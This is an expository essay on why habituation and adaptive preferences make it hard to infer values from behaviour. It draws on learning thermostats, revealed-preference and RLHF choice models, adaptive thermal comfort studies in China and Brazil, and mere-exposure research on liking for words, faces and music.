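# Habituation and adaptive preferences in comfort and taste as a problem for inferring values from behaviour

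## What behaviour is taken to reveal, and why changing tastes are a problem

Behavioural inference means working out what a person values from what they do (their choices, adjustments and clicks, and what they leave alone) rather than from what they say. Economists have relied on it since the 1930s, and learning thermostats, music services and much of the training of AI assistants now rely on it too. It becomes less reliable when people's preferences change. People habituate, responding less and less to a repeated or constant stimulus or condition. They also form adaptive preferences, which adjust to fit what is available to them. Indoor temperature and music are good cases for studying this problem because people increasingly leave both to automatic systems. The system that infers what someone likes may then also supply the conditions that shape those likes.

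### One home and four readings

Some thermostats learn from their owners' adjustments, and some music players learn from skips. According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, a Nest thermostat builds a schedule from the temperatures its owner picks and settles on one after about a week. After that, it learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes, such as the same change on two consecutive Mondays. *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025) uses Spotify data in which playing a track counts in its favour and skipping it counts against it.

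In the first weeks the owner turns the heating up and down and skips a lot of songs. A year later the owner touches neither device. The house sits at 19 °C in the evening and the player works through quiet acoustic music. Several things could have happened:

- The systems found what the owner likes. This person was always happiest at 19 °C with a guitar in the background, and the early adjustments led there.
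- The owner grew used to what the systems supplied. At first 19 °C felt chilly and the music dull, and after some months neither did.
- The owner stopped wanting what the systems never supplied. The player never offered any opera, say, and a mild wish for opera faded.
- Changing things was not worth the effort. The owner would still rather have 21 °C, but not enough to get up or open an app.

More than one of these can be partly true, and the owner may not know the mix.

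Engineers often have to choose one interpretation of ambiguous behaviour. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) takes a low number of manual overrides as a sign that a heating and cooling system has learned its occupants' preferences. But occupants may also leave a thermostat alone because they don't know how to use it. *Genie* (2016), a study of office thermostats, quotes an occupant who only learned where the thermostat was, and how to work it, when a colleague pointed it out. *Considering Durations and Replays to Improve Music Recommender Systems* (2017) counts a track as liked if someone has played it at least twice for more than 30 seconds without a skip, a definition that is debatable, as the paper concedes. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (2019) suggests that "lean-back" listeners, who let the music run, are even less likely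 to skip a song than people who picked it themselves, which would be odd if not skipping reliably showed liking.

Inferring comfort from thermostat adjustments also requires assumptions. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), an analysis of data from about 27,000 smart thermostats, assumes that when someone changes the setting by hand, the old setting had made them uncomfortable and the new one is comfortable. Most of these changes came after the person had spent some time at the old setting, so either discomfort builds slowly or people put up with it for a while. If they put up with it, the fact that they left the setting alone does not show that they were comfortable.

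The best field evidence on silence comes from Seasonal Savings, a service that shifts a Nest thermostat's schedule to save energy, with the owner's consent. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* describes changes of a fraction of a degree a day, totalling about 1 °C, and says "you'll hopefully never notice them". The thermostat makes subtler changes if the owner turns the temperature back, but can carry on if the owner does nothing. In a 2013 white paper, Nest said that spreading the changes over several weeks let people adjust, so the design relied on some habituation from the start.

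Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017) reports that more than a fifth of the survey respondents who had opted in did not remember doing so. Among those who remembered, 46% in summer and 42% in winter had left the new settings alone. Over half had noticed a change in temperature, and of those, 30% in summer and 21% in winter still changed nothing. Together, these figures imply that nearly two in five of the owners who left the settings alone in summer, and more than one in four in winter, had noticed the change. About a third of all respondents, whether or not they changed the settings, found their homes less comfortable. Only 7% of opted-in owners in summer and 5% in winter answered the survey, so the percentages are rough, but they still show that leaving the settings alone does not mean the same thing for every owner.

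Money also makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. Wietelman (2023) and co-authors studied households whose thermostats automatically cut air conditioning when electricity was expensive. People rarely overrode the feature, even when it left them uncomfortably warm, and the researchers interpret this as willingness to trade a little comfort for savings. They may well be right, but the data would look much the same if people had found overriding a nuisance.

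### From revealed preference to reward inference

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B was also affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for A over B. To be consistent, the shopper must then never buy B when A is affordable. Given enough consistent choices, and without asking the shopper anything, an economist can construct a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the shopper prefers more.

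In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish behavioural preferences, meaning whatever ranking fits a person's choices, from mental preferences, meaning the person's actual attitude to the options. Standard economics assumes that the two coincide, but Rubinstein and Salant see no reason in principle why they should. Suppose someone gets two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile, ignores the contents and picks candidate A because that file is on top. An observer would wrongly conclude that the person prefers A. Their extreme case is a person who reliably chooses whatever makes them least happy. These choices are consistent enough to fit a ranking, but it is the reverse of how happy the options make the person.

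Machine learning researchers adopted the method and much of the assumption. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses a person's actions to search for a reward function, a score for outcomes, that would make those actions sensible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and the program infers the scores from their choices. Recommender systems are commonly built on the assumption that the item a user engages with is the one they find most rewarding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces all three back to rational choice theory.

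People are not perfectly consistent, so these systems use a model of noisy choice. The usual one is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is the value of that option to the person, and β is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. The rule came out of psychology and economics in the late 1950s, where, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes, it goes by the names of Luce and Shepard. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a justification for the exponential. Suppose all you know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available by a certain amount on average. Many probability distributions fit that description, and this one builds in the fewest further assumptions. It is still the default: *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes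 the standard approach as one hidden reward function plus a fixed β.

Say a room at 21 °C is worth 1 to the owner and a room at 19 °C is worth 0. With β = 1, the weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the owner picks the warmer room with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. With β = 3 the probability is 95%. With β = 0 it is 50%, and the choices carry no information. A learner works backwards from the choices. If the owner chose 21 °C on 80 evenings out of 100, the odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value is ln 4, about 1.39. The choices determine only that product, so someone has to assume a β before the learner can say how much the owner cares about the warmer room.

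### Where the model holds preferences still

The formula has no term for time, so U(c) is the same on the first evening and the three-hundredth. This is the static-preference assumption, that the preferences a system is learning stay fixed while it learns them and acts on them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques generally make this assumption, and that it is unrealistic, partly because the systems themselves can change what people want.

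The assumption causes errors both when the system learns and when it acts. When the system learns, it pools choices from different times as if they were repeated measurements of one quantity. If the owner chooses 21 °C on 80 of 100 evenings early in the year and on 20 of 100 evenings late in the year, the pooled record is 100 out of 200, and the model estimates that the owner is indifferent. In fact, with β = 1, the owner preferred the warmer room by 1.39 early on and the cooler one by 1.39 later. When the system acts, it sets the temperature as though living at that temperature could not change U.

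A designer can soften the first problem by giving recent choices more weight, or by letting people start again. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes a reset that erases the learned preferences, for owners whose routine has changed a lot. These fixes help a system keep up with changing preferences, but they don't show why the preferences changed, and a gradual change may never prompt anyone to use the reset.

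Silence can go into the same formula. Let the owner either leave the room at 19 °C or change it to 21 °C at an effort cost k. With β = 1, the odds of leaving it alone depend only on the sum

U(19) − U(21) + k

Suppose the owner leaves the setting alone on 88 evenings out of 100, which makes the sum about 2. Four readings predict this equally well. The owner may always have preferred 19 °C by 2, with effort playing no part. The owner may have started out preferring 21 °C by 1, and living at 19 °C has since raised the value of 19 °C by 3. The value of 21 °C may instead have dropped by 3 because the house is never that warm. Or the owner may still prefer 21 °C by 1, but the effort of changing the setting, k, is 3. A learner that leaves k out of its model and holds U fixed can represent only the first reading, so it will report that the owner prefers 19 °C whichever reading is true.

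More data of the same kind would not separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants, even if the learner favours simple explanations, because many combinations of wants and ways of acting on them produce the same behaviour. They also remark, in discussing revealed preference, that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that the person wanted to fail, which fits the owner on the sofa well.

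Behaviour can also change while preferences stay the same, because people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this case mathematically. If the learner is only guaranteed to do nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed policy, an observer can in general recover the learner's favourite action in each situation, but not how the other actions rank. An observer who assumes that the learner's choices are noisy can recover more, with error bounds that depend on how often the learner visited each situation. This is a problem for the music player, which has hardly any evidence about opera because it never played any.

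### Preference, taste, comfort and value

People use "preference", "taste", "comfort" and "value" loosely, but the differences matter here. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A taste is a liking that needs no further reason, such as a liking for minor keys. It need not show up in any choice; Rubinstein and Salant's example is preferring one season to another. Comfort is a bodily condition, roughly not wanting the room warmer or cooler. A value is something the person thinks matters and could give reasons for, like not wasting fuel or keeping the house warm enough for a frail parent.

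One choice can involve all of these. An owner who leaves the heating at 19 °C may feel slightly cold, enjoy the crisp air, and care about the gas bill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that records only the resulting choice loses the reasons and values it would need to decide what to do when circumstances change. The record of settings does not show whether this owner would want 21 °C if gas became cheap.

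In a related criticism of recommender systems, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) observes that people reply to posts because they are angry and watch addictive videos out of temptation, so engagement is evidence of value but not the same thing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users with inconsistent preferences, who can spend long sessions on a platform and get very little out of them. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, enough self-control and a richer set of options. The silent home most obviously fails the last of these conditions.

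Behavioural inference looks most useful for comfort and taste, because people are often bad at putting them into words. Many people could not say within two degrees what temperature they like, and would struggle to explain why they like one song and not another. In the Oregon survey, about a third of the respondents who had noticed no change in temperature had overridden the settings anyway. They may have had other reasons, but people do seem able to act on warmth that they could not have reported. Asking is also impractical at scale. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) notes that explicit ratings are scarce and that automatic playlists have to rely almost entirely on signals such as skips. Behavioural records, by contrast, can be very large. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) uses about 11 million listens by 40,600 people, with each listen marked as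 positive or as a skip.

Comfort and taste also change easily with exposure to a stimulus or condition, whether or not the person chose it. A winter in a warmer house probably won't change someone's view that heating an empty room is wasteful, but it can change the temperature at which they feel neither hot nor cold, because that feeling doesn't rest on a principle. Exposure also affects which songs people skip. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) finds that, in a model trained on data from the radio service Pandora, skips look much more like thumbs-down than thumbs-up. It also notes that a listener may give a song a thumbs-up and later skip it because it has been played too often, in which case the player itself caused the skip. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns more generally that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it has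 helped to induce, intensify or narrow, and that revealed preferences are then no longer independent evidence of how well people are doing.

A changed taste is not necessarily a corrupted one. People learn to like coffee, dissonant music and cold bedrooms, often with someone else teaching them, and most are glad they did. Carroll and colleagues make the same allowance for AI systems, noting that influencing the person may be the main reason for having an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. If the music player led its owner from pop songs to string quartets over the year, and the owner now loves string quartets, the system caused that preference, but it is hard to see what the owner has lost. A learner that discarded every preference it had influenced would discard this one too.

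## How comfort temperature follows the indoor climate people live in

An owner who leaves the heating at 19 °C for a year may have got used to it. Researchers have argued for half a century about how far people adapt to indoor temperatures. Comfort temperature is the temperature at which a person, as adapted at that moment, wants it neither warmer nor cooler. A thermostat could infer a fixed comfort temperature from the owner's behaviour, but if comfort temperature drifts towards whatever temperature the person lives in, a thermostat that controls the heating is partly measuring the effect of its own past settings.

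### Fanger's equation and the adaptive model

Around 1970 the Danish engineer Per Ole Fanger treated comfort as a problem of heat balance, in which the body has to lose heat at the same rate as it produces it. His equation takes four inputs describing the room (air temperature, the radiant temperature of its surfaces, humidity and air speed) and two describing the person (clothing, and the heat that their activity generates). The result is the predicted mean vote (PMV), the average answer a large group would give on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The equation has no input for the person's past, so two people in the same clothes at neighbouring desks get the same prediction even if one grew up in Lagos and the other in Helsinki.

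In the 1970s Michael Humphreys and Fergus Nicol, at Britain's Building Research Establishment, compared comfort surveys from many climates and found that people in warmer places were comfortable at warmer indoor temperatures. Their explanation, the adaptive principle, was that people who feel uncomfortable change themselves or the building until they feel comfortable again. De Dear, in *Creating the Evidence for Adaptive Comfort*, recalls Fanger telling Humphreys at a conference that his graph had two problems, "the X axis and the Y axis". Fanger was joking, but the objection was fair, because Humphreys had plotted comfort against temperature and left out the other five inputs to Fanger's equation. If people in hot places wear less and sit in a breeze, the equation can account for their comfort without any change in the people themselves.

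De Dear's doctoral research tested this in offices in Darwin, Brisbane and Melbourne, measuring all six inputs at the moment each worker filled in a questionnaire. In the 1990s de Dear and Gail Brager pooled similar surveys from around the world and built an adaptive model from them. The American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) put the model into its comfort standard, Standard 55, in 2004. Parkinson, de Dear and Brager (2020), in *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model*, give the formula as

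comfort temperature = 0.31 × mean outdoor temperature + 17.8 °C

where the outdoor figure, according to ASHRAE's *Addendum e to Standard 55-2020* (2021), comes from averaging daily mean temperatures over a period.

Cândido (2010), in *Indoor Air Movement Acceptability and Thermal Comfort in Hot-Humid Climates*, reports a monthly mean outdoor temperature of 25.3 °C during a hot-season survey in Maceió, on the coast of north-east Brazil. For that month, the formula gives an indoor comfort temperature of 0.31 × 25.3 + 17.8 = 25.6 °C. For a cool spring month with a mean of 12 °C, it gives 21.5 °C. The outdoor means differ by 13.3 °C and the comfort temperatures by 4.1 °C, so the comfort temperature rises by a little under a third of a degree for each degree outdoors.

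ASHRAE (2020) limits the formula to spaces with no mechanical cooling installed and no heating running, where people can vary their clothing and the mean outdoor temperature is between 10 and 33.5 °C. The formula therefore does not cover the house at 19 °C in winter.

### Adapting to the building

Parkinson and colleagues repeated the original analysis on 60,321 questionnaires from offices. For each building they fitted a line relating people's votes to the indoor temperature, and took the neutral temperature to be the one at which the line predicts a vote of 0. In naturally ventilated buildings, the neutral temperature rose by 0.28 °C for each degree rise in outdoor temperature, close to the 0.31 °C in the standard. Asian buildings had neutral temperatures 1 to 2 °C higher than Western ones in comparable outdoor climates.

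Outdoor temperature mattered much less in air-conditioned buildings, so researchers had long thought the adaptive model did not apply to them. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced outdoor temperature with each building's average indoor temperature, that average accounted for 96 to 98% of the variation in neutral temperature, with the same slope in naturally ventilated, mixed and air-conditioned buildings. They conclude that people adapt to the temperatures they have recently experienced, indoors or outdoors, and office workers get most of that exposure indoors.

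Such a close match does not prove that exposure alone explains it. People also adjust buildings to suit themselves, and facilities managers respond to complaints, so indoor temperatures would sit near preferred ones even if nobody adapted. Adaptation also has limits. Parkinson and colleagues mention American government offices that ran well below 25.6 °C, which the offices' operator had identified as the upper end of the best summer range. Although the workers had plenty of exposure to cold offices, 61% of them felt too cold.

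Even so, Parkinson and colleagues hesitate to base a recommended temperature for air-conditioned buildings on what occupants find neutral, because those occupants had "adapted to overcooling". The same problem arises for a learning thermostat whenever its data come from people who have been living with its settings. Parkinson and colleagues suggest raising summer temperatures in small steps over a couple of weeks to give people time to adapt. Nest's Seasonal Savings uses much the same approach.

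### Clothing, acclimatisation and expectation

In their 1998 review, *Thermal Adaptation in the Built Environment*, Brager and de Dear divide adaptation into three processes:

- Behavioural adjustment: people change their clothes, open windows or turn on fans.
- Physiological acclimatisation: the body's own responses change with repeated exposure. In heat, for example, people start to sweat sooner.
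- Habituation and expectation: people react less to a familiar condition, or come to regard it as normal.

In *Guideline to bridge the gap between adaptive thermal comfort theory and building*, Hellwig, Mora and colleagues (2020) describe comfort as a self-regulating system, in contrast to the older static view.

Behavioural adaptation is the easiest kind to measure. Parkinson and colleagues reran their analysis with an index that combines temperature with humidity, air speed, clothing and the other inputs to Fanger's equation. In naturally ventilated buildings the slope fell from 0.28 to 0.18, so Fanger's objection was partly right, and lighter clothes, moving air and humidity explain about a third of the effect. The rest of the effect could come from acclimatisation, expectation or the freedom to adjust things, and we can't tell from the database how much each contributes. Brager and de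 Dear had found a similar pattern in 2001. According to BNP Media's *The Comfort Zone*, PMV predicted comfort temperatures very well in air-conditioned buildings but not in naturally ventilated ones, and they proposed psychological adaptation to explain the difference.

De Dear takes his theory of expectation from the psychologist Harry Helson, who held that people judge any stimulus against a baseline set by their previous experience. A day that Londoners call a heatwave would seem ordinary in Sydney. To allow for expectation, Fanger and Jørn Toftum added an expectancy factor in 2002 that shrinks the predicted vote for people in warm climates without air conditioning. A later field study in a hot, humid part of India put the factor at 0.7, which would turn a predicted +2 (warm) into +1.4. ITeh's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment*, which summarises recent international guidance, describes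 another adaptive version of PMV, with coefficients for how people adapt.

### Either side of China's heating boundary

Since the 1950s, Chinese policy has provided district heating, which supplies many buildings from a central source, to cities north of the Huai River but not to those south of it. In winter, homes in Beijing and Harbin are at roughly 19 to 24 °C, and homes in Shanghai and Chongqing at 8 to 14 °C. Individual households did not choose this difference, so it is useful for studying whether the indoor temperatures people live in affect which temperatures they find comfortable.

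Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Indoor climate experience, migration, and thermal comfort expectation in buildings*, ran an online survey there over two winters. They analysed 4,411 of the 5,168 responses, leaving out southerners who had radiators or underfloor heating and northerners who had no district heating. Respondents rated how warm or cold homes in their region generally felt in winter and how comfortable that was, and answered the same questions about humidity. Migrants rated both their old region, from memory, and their new one. The table gives average comfort ratings on a scale from −3 (very uncomfortable) to +3 (very comfortable).

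| Group | People | Temperature, north | Temperature, south | Humidity, north | Humidity, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lived in the north | 988 | 0.68 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Moved from north to south | 669 | 1.19 | −0.32 | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| Moved from south to north | 1,138 | 0.85 | −0.42 | −0.13 | 0.39 |
| Always lived in the south | 1,616 | – | 0.20 | – | 0.88 |

Lifelong northerners mostly described their homes as neutral, and lifelong southerners mostly described theirs as cool. Yet 71% of the northerners' votes and 60% of the southerners' were on the comfortable side, if half of the "unclear" votes are counted as comfortable. If none are, the shares are 66% and 54%.

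The southerners were less comfortable by about a third of a standard deviation, but they felt colder by more than a full standard deviation. Many of them evidently felt cool and were fairly content with it. Luo and colleagues write that the two groups' comfort votes did not differ significantly, but their table gives p = 0.041, below their threshold of 0.05. That figure also looks too high, since the averages, spreads and sample sizes in the table imply a p-value far below 0.001.

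Luo and colleagues defined a "demand factor" to compare how demanding the groups were. For each of the seven answers on the scale from cold to hot, they calculated the percentage of people giving that answer who were uncomfortable. They added up a group's seven percentages and divided the sum by the same sum for all respondents. A score above 1 means that people in the group were more likely than average to be uncomfortable at the same reported sensation. The lifelong northerners scored 405 / 357 = 1.13 and the lifelong southerners 287 / 357 = 0.80, which Luo and colleagues interpret as northerners having become fussier.

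The data don't fully support that interpretation, because the sum gives every answer equal weight, however few people chose it. About 80% of the gap comes from three answers (cold, warm and hot), each of which got only 8 to 14 votes from one of the groups. When people called their homes slightly cool, northerners were uncomfortable in 44% of votes and southerners in 41%. For neutral, the figures were 15% and 14%. The gap was larger for cool, at 65% against 52%, but only 57 of those votes came from northerners. The northerners may well be fussier, but probably by less than the two demand factors suggest.

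### Quick to accept heating, slow to give it up

Luo and colleagues also grouped the migrants by how long ago they had moved. Northerners in their first year in the south rated southern homes comfortable in about 30% of their votes. This share rose with time since the move, to 59% among those who had been there for more than four years, about the same as for lifelong southerners. Southerners who had moved north were comfortable almost at once, with 73% to 83% of their votes comfortable and no trend over time. Their demand factor rose to about the northern level within a year. Luo and colleagues conclude that people adapt to heating within a year but need more than four years to adapt to going without it. Luo, de Dear and colleagues (2016), in *The dynamics of thermal comfort expectations*, had reported the same asymmetry from an earlier analysis of the same survey, so the two papers are not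 independent evidence for it.

These comparisons are between different people, not the same people followed over four years. Northerners who hated cold homes may have gone back north or installed better heating, in which case those who remained would look well adapted even if nobody had changed. It is also doubtful that the southerners' quick contentment is adaptation, since someone who walks into a room at 21 °C after years at 10 °C doesn't need to get used to it. The rise in their demand factor is a better sign of adaptation because it suggests that their standards went up, but that measure is even less reliable in these smaller groups.

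If the asymmetry is real, an automatic heating system that keeps a home slightly too warm would soon make its owner want that temperature, and getting used to a cooler home again would be slow and unpleasant. The owner's complaints about the cold would then look like evidence of a long-standing preference for warmth.

### Why humidity came out differently

Migrants who had moved north and those who had moved south both thought the heated north had more comfortable winter temperatures, but each group preferred the humidity of the region it came from. In winter, relative humidity is roughly 20 to 40% in northern homes and around 65 to 85% in southern ones.

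The simplest explanation for the temperature result is that exposure changes how well people tolerate a cold home without removing a widely shared preference for a warm one. Homesickness cannot explain it, because the southerners would then have preferred southern homes, and nor can adaptation to the new region, because the northerners who had moved south preferred the north. Lifelong southerners' contentment is therefore weak evidence of what they would choose after a winter with heating. People seem to have no shared preference between dry and damp air, so upbringing matters more for humidity. According to Luo and colleagues, moving north is an improvement in temperature, while both regions are some way from an ideal humidity of about 50%.

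People may also just not notice humidity much. Respondents' overall acceptance of their indoor climate correlated strongly with thermal comfort (0.78 to 0.89) but only weakly with humidity comfort (0.12 to 0.49). When people barely notice something, their answers to a question about it may reflect their general feelings about home.

Luo and colleagues asked for general impressions and measured no temperatures. The migrants rated their old homes from memory, and Luo and colleagues suspect that contrast with the new home exaggerated both the good and the bad memories. The respondents were mostly students. Luo and colleagues write that over 80% of each group were aged 20 to 30, but by their own figures only half of the lifelong northerners were in that range and nearly 30% were over 40. Some of the difference between northerners and southerners could therefore be due to age.

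### Migrants in climate chambers and in their own rooms

Climate chambers avoid the problem of memory, because researchers set the temperature and test the same people again later. In *Perceptive and physiological adaptation of migrants with different thermal experiences*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeatedly tested people over days, weeks, months and seasons after they had moved to China's "cold" climate zone from zones with severe cold, hot summers and cold winters, or hot summers and warm winters. Adapting to cold took a bigger change in exposure than adapting to heat, which fits the asymmetry in the survey.

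*Thermal comfort environment for migrants* (2021) describes a two-year chamber experiment with migrants from the same three zones. Over time, those from the zone with hot summers and cold winters became more sensitive to temperature, and those from the severely cold zone became less so. After two years, the three groups found nearly the same temperatures comfortable. Their lower limits were within 0.3 °C of each other, at about 23.5 °C, and their upper limits within 0.2 °C, at just under 28 °C. This is good evidence that a shared climate can reduce the differences in comfort produced by people's thermal histories, at least among people young or mobile enough to migrate and join such an experiment.

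People who control their own heating may not converge in this way. In *Exploring the link between thermal experience and adaptation to a new climate* (2018), Amin and Teli surveyed 48 residents of single-occupancy housing in Southampton, England, four times between October and April. Some were long-term UK residents, and others had recently arrived from cooler or warmer climates. Neither group of newcomers showed any sign of moving towards the long-term residents' preferences. Newcomers from cooler climates kept their rooms warmer, and 94% had had heating in their previous homes.

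Six months may have been too short, since the Chinese experiment ran for two years. But the difference in control probably matters too. People who can turn up the heating can recreate the indoor climate they came from, which leaves them little to adapt to. If so, someone with a manual thermostat can keep an old preference for years. An automatic system that gradually changes the temperature could also change the preference, by exposing people to a different indoor climate.

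Behaviour can be hard to interpret even when people can control the temperature. Among newcomers to Southampton from warm climates, comfort temperature was unrelated to room temperature. Amin and Teli suggest that these newcomers were unfamiliar with heating systems, since only 17% had had heating before. A learner that inferred their preferences from their room temperatures would have been wrong.

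### Air conditioning in Maceió

People who work in air conditioning may come to want it elsewhere. In a paper reprinted in the thesis, Cândido and co-authors asked whether occupants of buildings in hot, humid climates become "addicted" to it. They collected 975 questionnaires from university students in naturally ventilated studios in Maceió, where the students could open windows and use ceiling fans. Of these, 445 came from students who had air conditioning at work and 530 from students who did not.

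The two groups felt about equally warm. Asked on the questionnaire which kind of cooling they would like in the room, 65.7% of the students with air conditioning at work chose air conditioning, compared with about a third of the others. The gap was as wide in mild rooms as in hot ones. At 24.5 °C, 50% of the students with air conditioning at work wanted it in the room, compared with 2% of the others. At 29.5 °C, the shares were 88% and 40%.

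Cândido also reports that the exposed students more often wanted the room cooler, at every temperature. That result is less secure, because the paper's breakdown of answers by preferred type of cooling implies that about 69% of each group wanted it cooler overall. The paper gives firmer evidence that exposure was associated with a different view of how a building should be cooled.

The students were not assigned to their workplaces at random. Those with air conditioning at work may have come from richer families, or may have chosen those jobs because they dislike heat. They may also have known from experience that air conditioning works. "Addiction" suggests that exposure created a need and that people suffer without it, and a single round of questionnaires cannot establish either.

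### Acclimatised bodies or changed expectations

The two studies that asked about sensation separately from comfort or preference both point towards expectation more than bodily change. In Maceió, students exposed to office air conditioning mostly didn't feel hotter than other students in the same rooms. They should have felt hotter if the air conditioning had changed their bodies. Southern Chinese people said that their homes felt cool, and most of them found that comfortable, whereas they should have called their homes neutral if their bodies had fully acclimatised to 10 °C.

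Expectation can affect sensation votes too, however. Someone raised in a cold flat may be used to the cold and so say "cool" where a Beijing resident would say "cold". The chamber evidence also suggests that the balance between psychological and physiological adaptation depends on where people come from. Dong and colleagues recorded both kinds of response and found that psychological adaptation dominated among migrants from the south and physiological adaptation among those from the north. At the moderate temperatures found in most buildings, expectation probably accounts for more of the change than acclimatisation does, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much each contributes.

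Recent longitudinal work shows how hard it is to measure changes in people's neutral temperature. Bavaresco, Loeser and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive resilience of indoor thermal comfort in a mixed-mode office*, monitored 21 people in an office in Florianópolis, in southern Brazil, during the unusually hot year of 2023. They measured skin temperature and heart rate, and collected a questionnaire every half hour on test days. On hotter days, people wore lighter clothes and used the building's controls to increase air movement. The estimated change in their neutral temperature depended on the statistical method. It fell by 1.12 °C on hotter days when the researchers predicted people's votes from indoor conditions, but rose by 0.12 °C when they predicted indoor conditions from the votes. The two methods make different assumptions about where the noise is, and their results can differ widely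 when votes are erratic and the office temperature doesn't vary much. A thermostat usually provides far less data than this study collected, with only occasional adjustments and no votes or skin temperatures.

The owner at 19 °C may have physically acclimatised, in which case the room no longer feels cold and little is lost by keeping it there. But if only the owner's expectations have dropped, the owner may still feel chilly every evening and regard that as normal for winter. The thermostat records no adjustments in either case. The Maceió questionnaire could detect this kind of difference because it asked people separately how warm they felt and what they wanted.

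## How liking changes with repeated exposure

Suppose the quiet acoustic music bored the owner in the first month and no longer does. This might be the mere-exposure effect, in which repeated contact with something makes people like it more, even without any reward. If so, the player's prediction about the owner's taste came true because the player kept playing the music. But repetition can also put people off a song, or help them hear something in it that they missed at first. All of these effects change what people play and skip, but they imply quite different things about what people value.

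### Zajonc's words, characters and faces

Modern research on the effect began with the American psychologist Robert Zajonc, whose *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) started with correlations. When high-school students rated seven vegetables, their order of preference almost matched the order of farm output, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Zajonc saw that such correlations don't show whether liking causes exposure or exposure causes liking. Growers may plant a lot of roses because people like them, or people may like roses because they see so many. Play counts on a music service are ambiguous in the same way, and it takes an experiment to tell the two explanations apart.

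In the first experiment, 72 people read made-up "Turkish" words aloud from cards, at about two seconds a card. There were 12 words, and each person saw two of them 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice, two once and two not at all. Zajonc then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something bad or good, on a scale from 0 to 6. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least 5 times than from people who had seen them twice at most. If exposure made no difference, that would happen about once in 4,000 experiments. A pleasant sound could not explain the result, because each word that some people saw 25 times was new to others.

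Pronouncing a word gets easier with practice, so Zajonc repeated his experiment on spoken words using Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. Repeated exposure raised the ratings of 11 of the 12 characters, and of 9 of 12 faces from a college yearbook in another experiment. Only the experiment with faces asked about liking, by having people rate how much they might like the man in the photograph. The experiments with words and characters asked what each might mean, which is close to liking but not the same.

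The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 showing to 5 added about as much as going from 5 to 25. If music works the same way, a music player has most of its influence over the owner's liking for a track during the first few plays, when it has hardly any record of what the owner thought of the track beforehand.

Exposure seems to affect choices as well as ratings. Zajonc describes an experiment in which women saw nonsense syllables on slides and then chose between boxes of nylon stockings that carried the syllables as brand names. They tended to choose the brand whose name they had seen more often. An economist who saw only the choices would conclude that the women preferred those stockings.

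People may pay more attention to things they like less. In work by Albert Harrison that Zajonc cites, one group rated how much they liked various words, characters and faces, while another group explored them freely. The correlations between liking and exploration were between −0.60 and −0.69. A system that treated time spent looking as a sign of liking would have ranked the items roughly backwards.

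### Liking that rises and then falls

Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles. Overall, liking rose with exposure and then fell, in an upside-down U. A simple formula for such a curve is

liking after n exposures = a + bn − cn²

where a is the liking at the start, and b and c are positive numbers. Liking peaks when n = b / 2c. With b = 0.4 and c = 0.02, say, it rises for 10 exposures and is back where it started after 20.

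Fitting this formula can exaggerate the fall, because a curve that climbs quickly and then flattens out, as Zajonc's did, also gives a positive c. Liking falls during an experiment only if the exposures continue past the peak.

Montoya and colleagues found the upside-down U for all visual stimuli but not for sounds. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than 10 seconds or more than a minute, and when people gave their ratings after seeing everything. They conclude that existing explanations of the effect do not account for these results. The effect is fairly small. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, cites estimates ranging from 0.22 standard deviations for Chinese characters to 0.41 for polygons.

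The exception for sounds is odd, since most people can name a song they have heard too often. One possible explanation is that most studies stopped before listeners got bored. *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) counted about 20 earlier studies of repeated music, and only two had used more than 20 presentations.

In their own first experiment, students heard short, rather unmusical sequences of piano notes 4, 16 or 64 times. Thirty students counted the notes. Another 20 heard the sequences quietly in the left ear while a Stephen King story played in the right, and pressed a button whenever the narrator said "the" or "and". Liking barely changed among the students who counted notes, staying between 3.72 and 3.85 on a 7-point scale, even though they remembered the sequences very well, and better than the other group did.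 Among those following the story, liking rose with the number of hearings.

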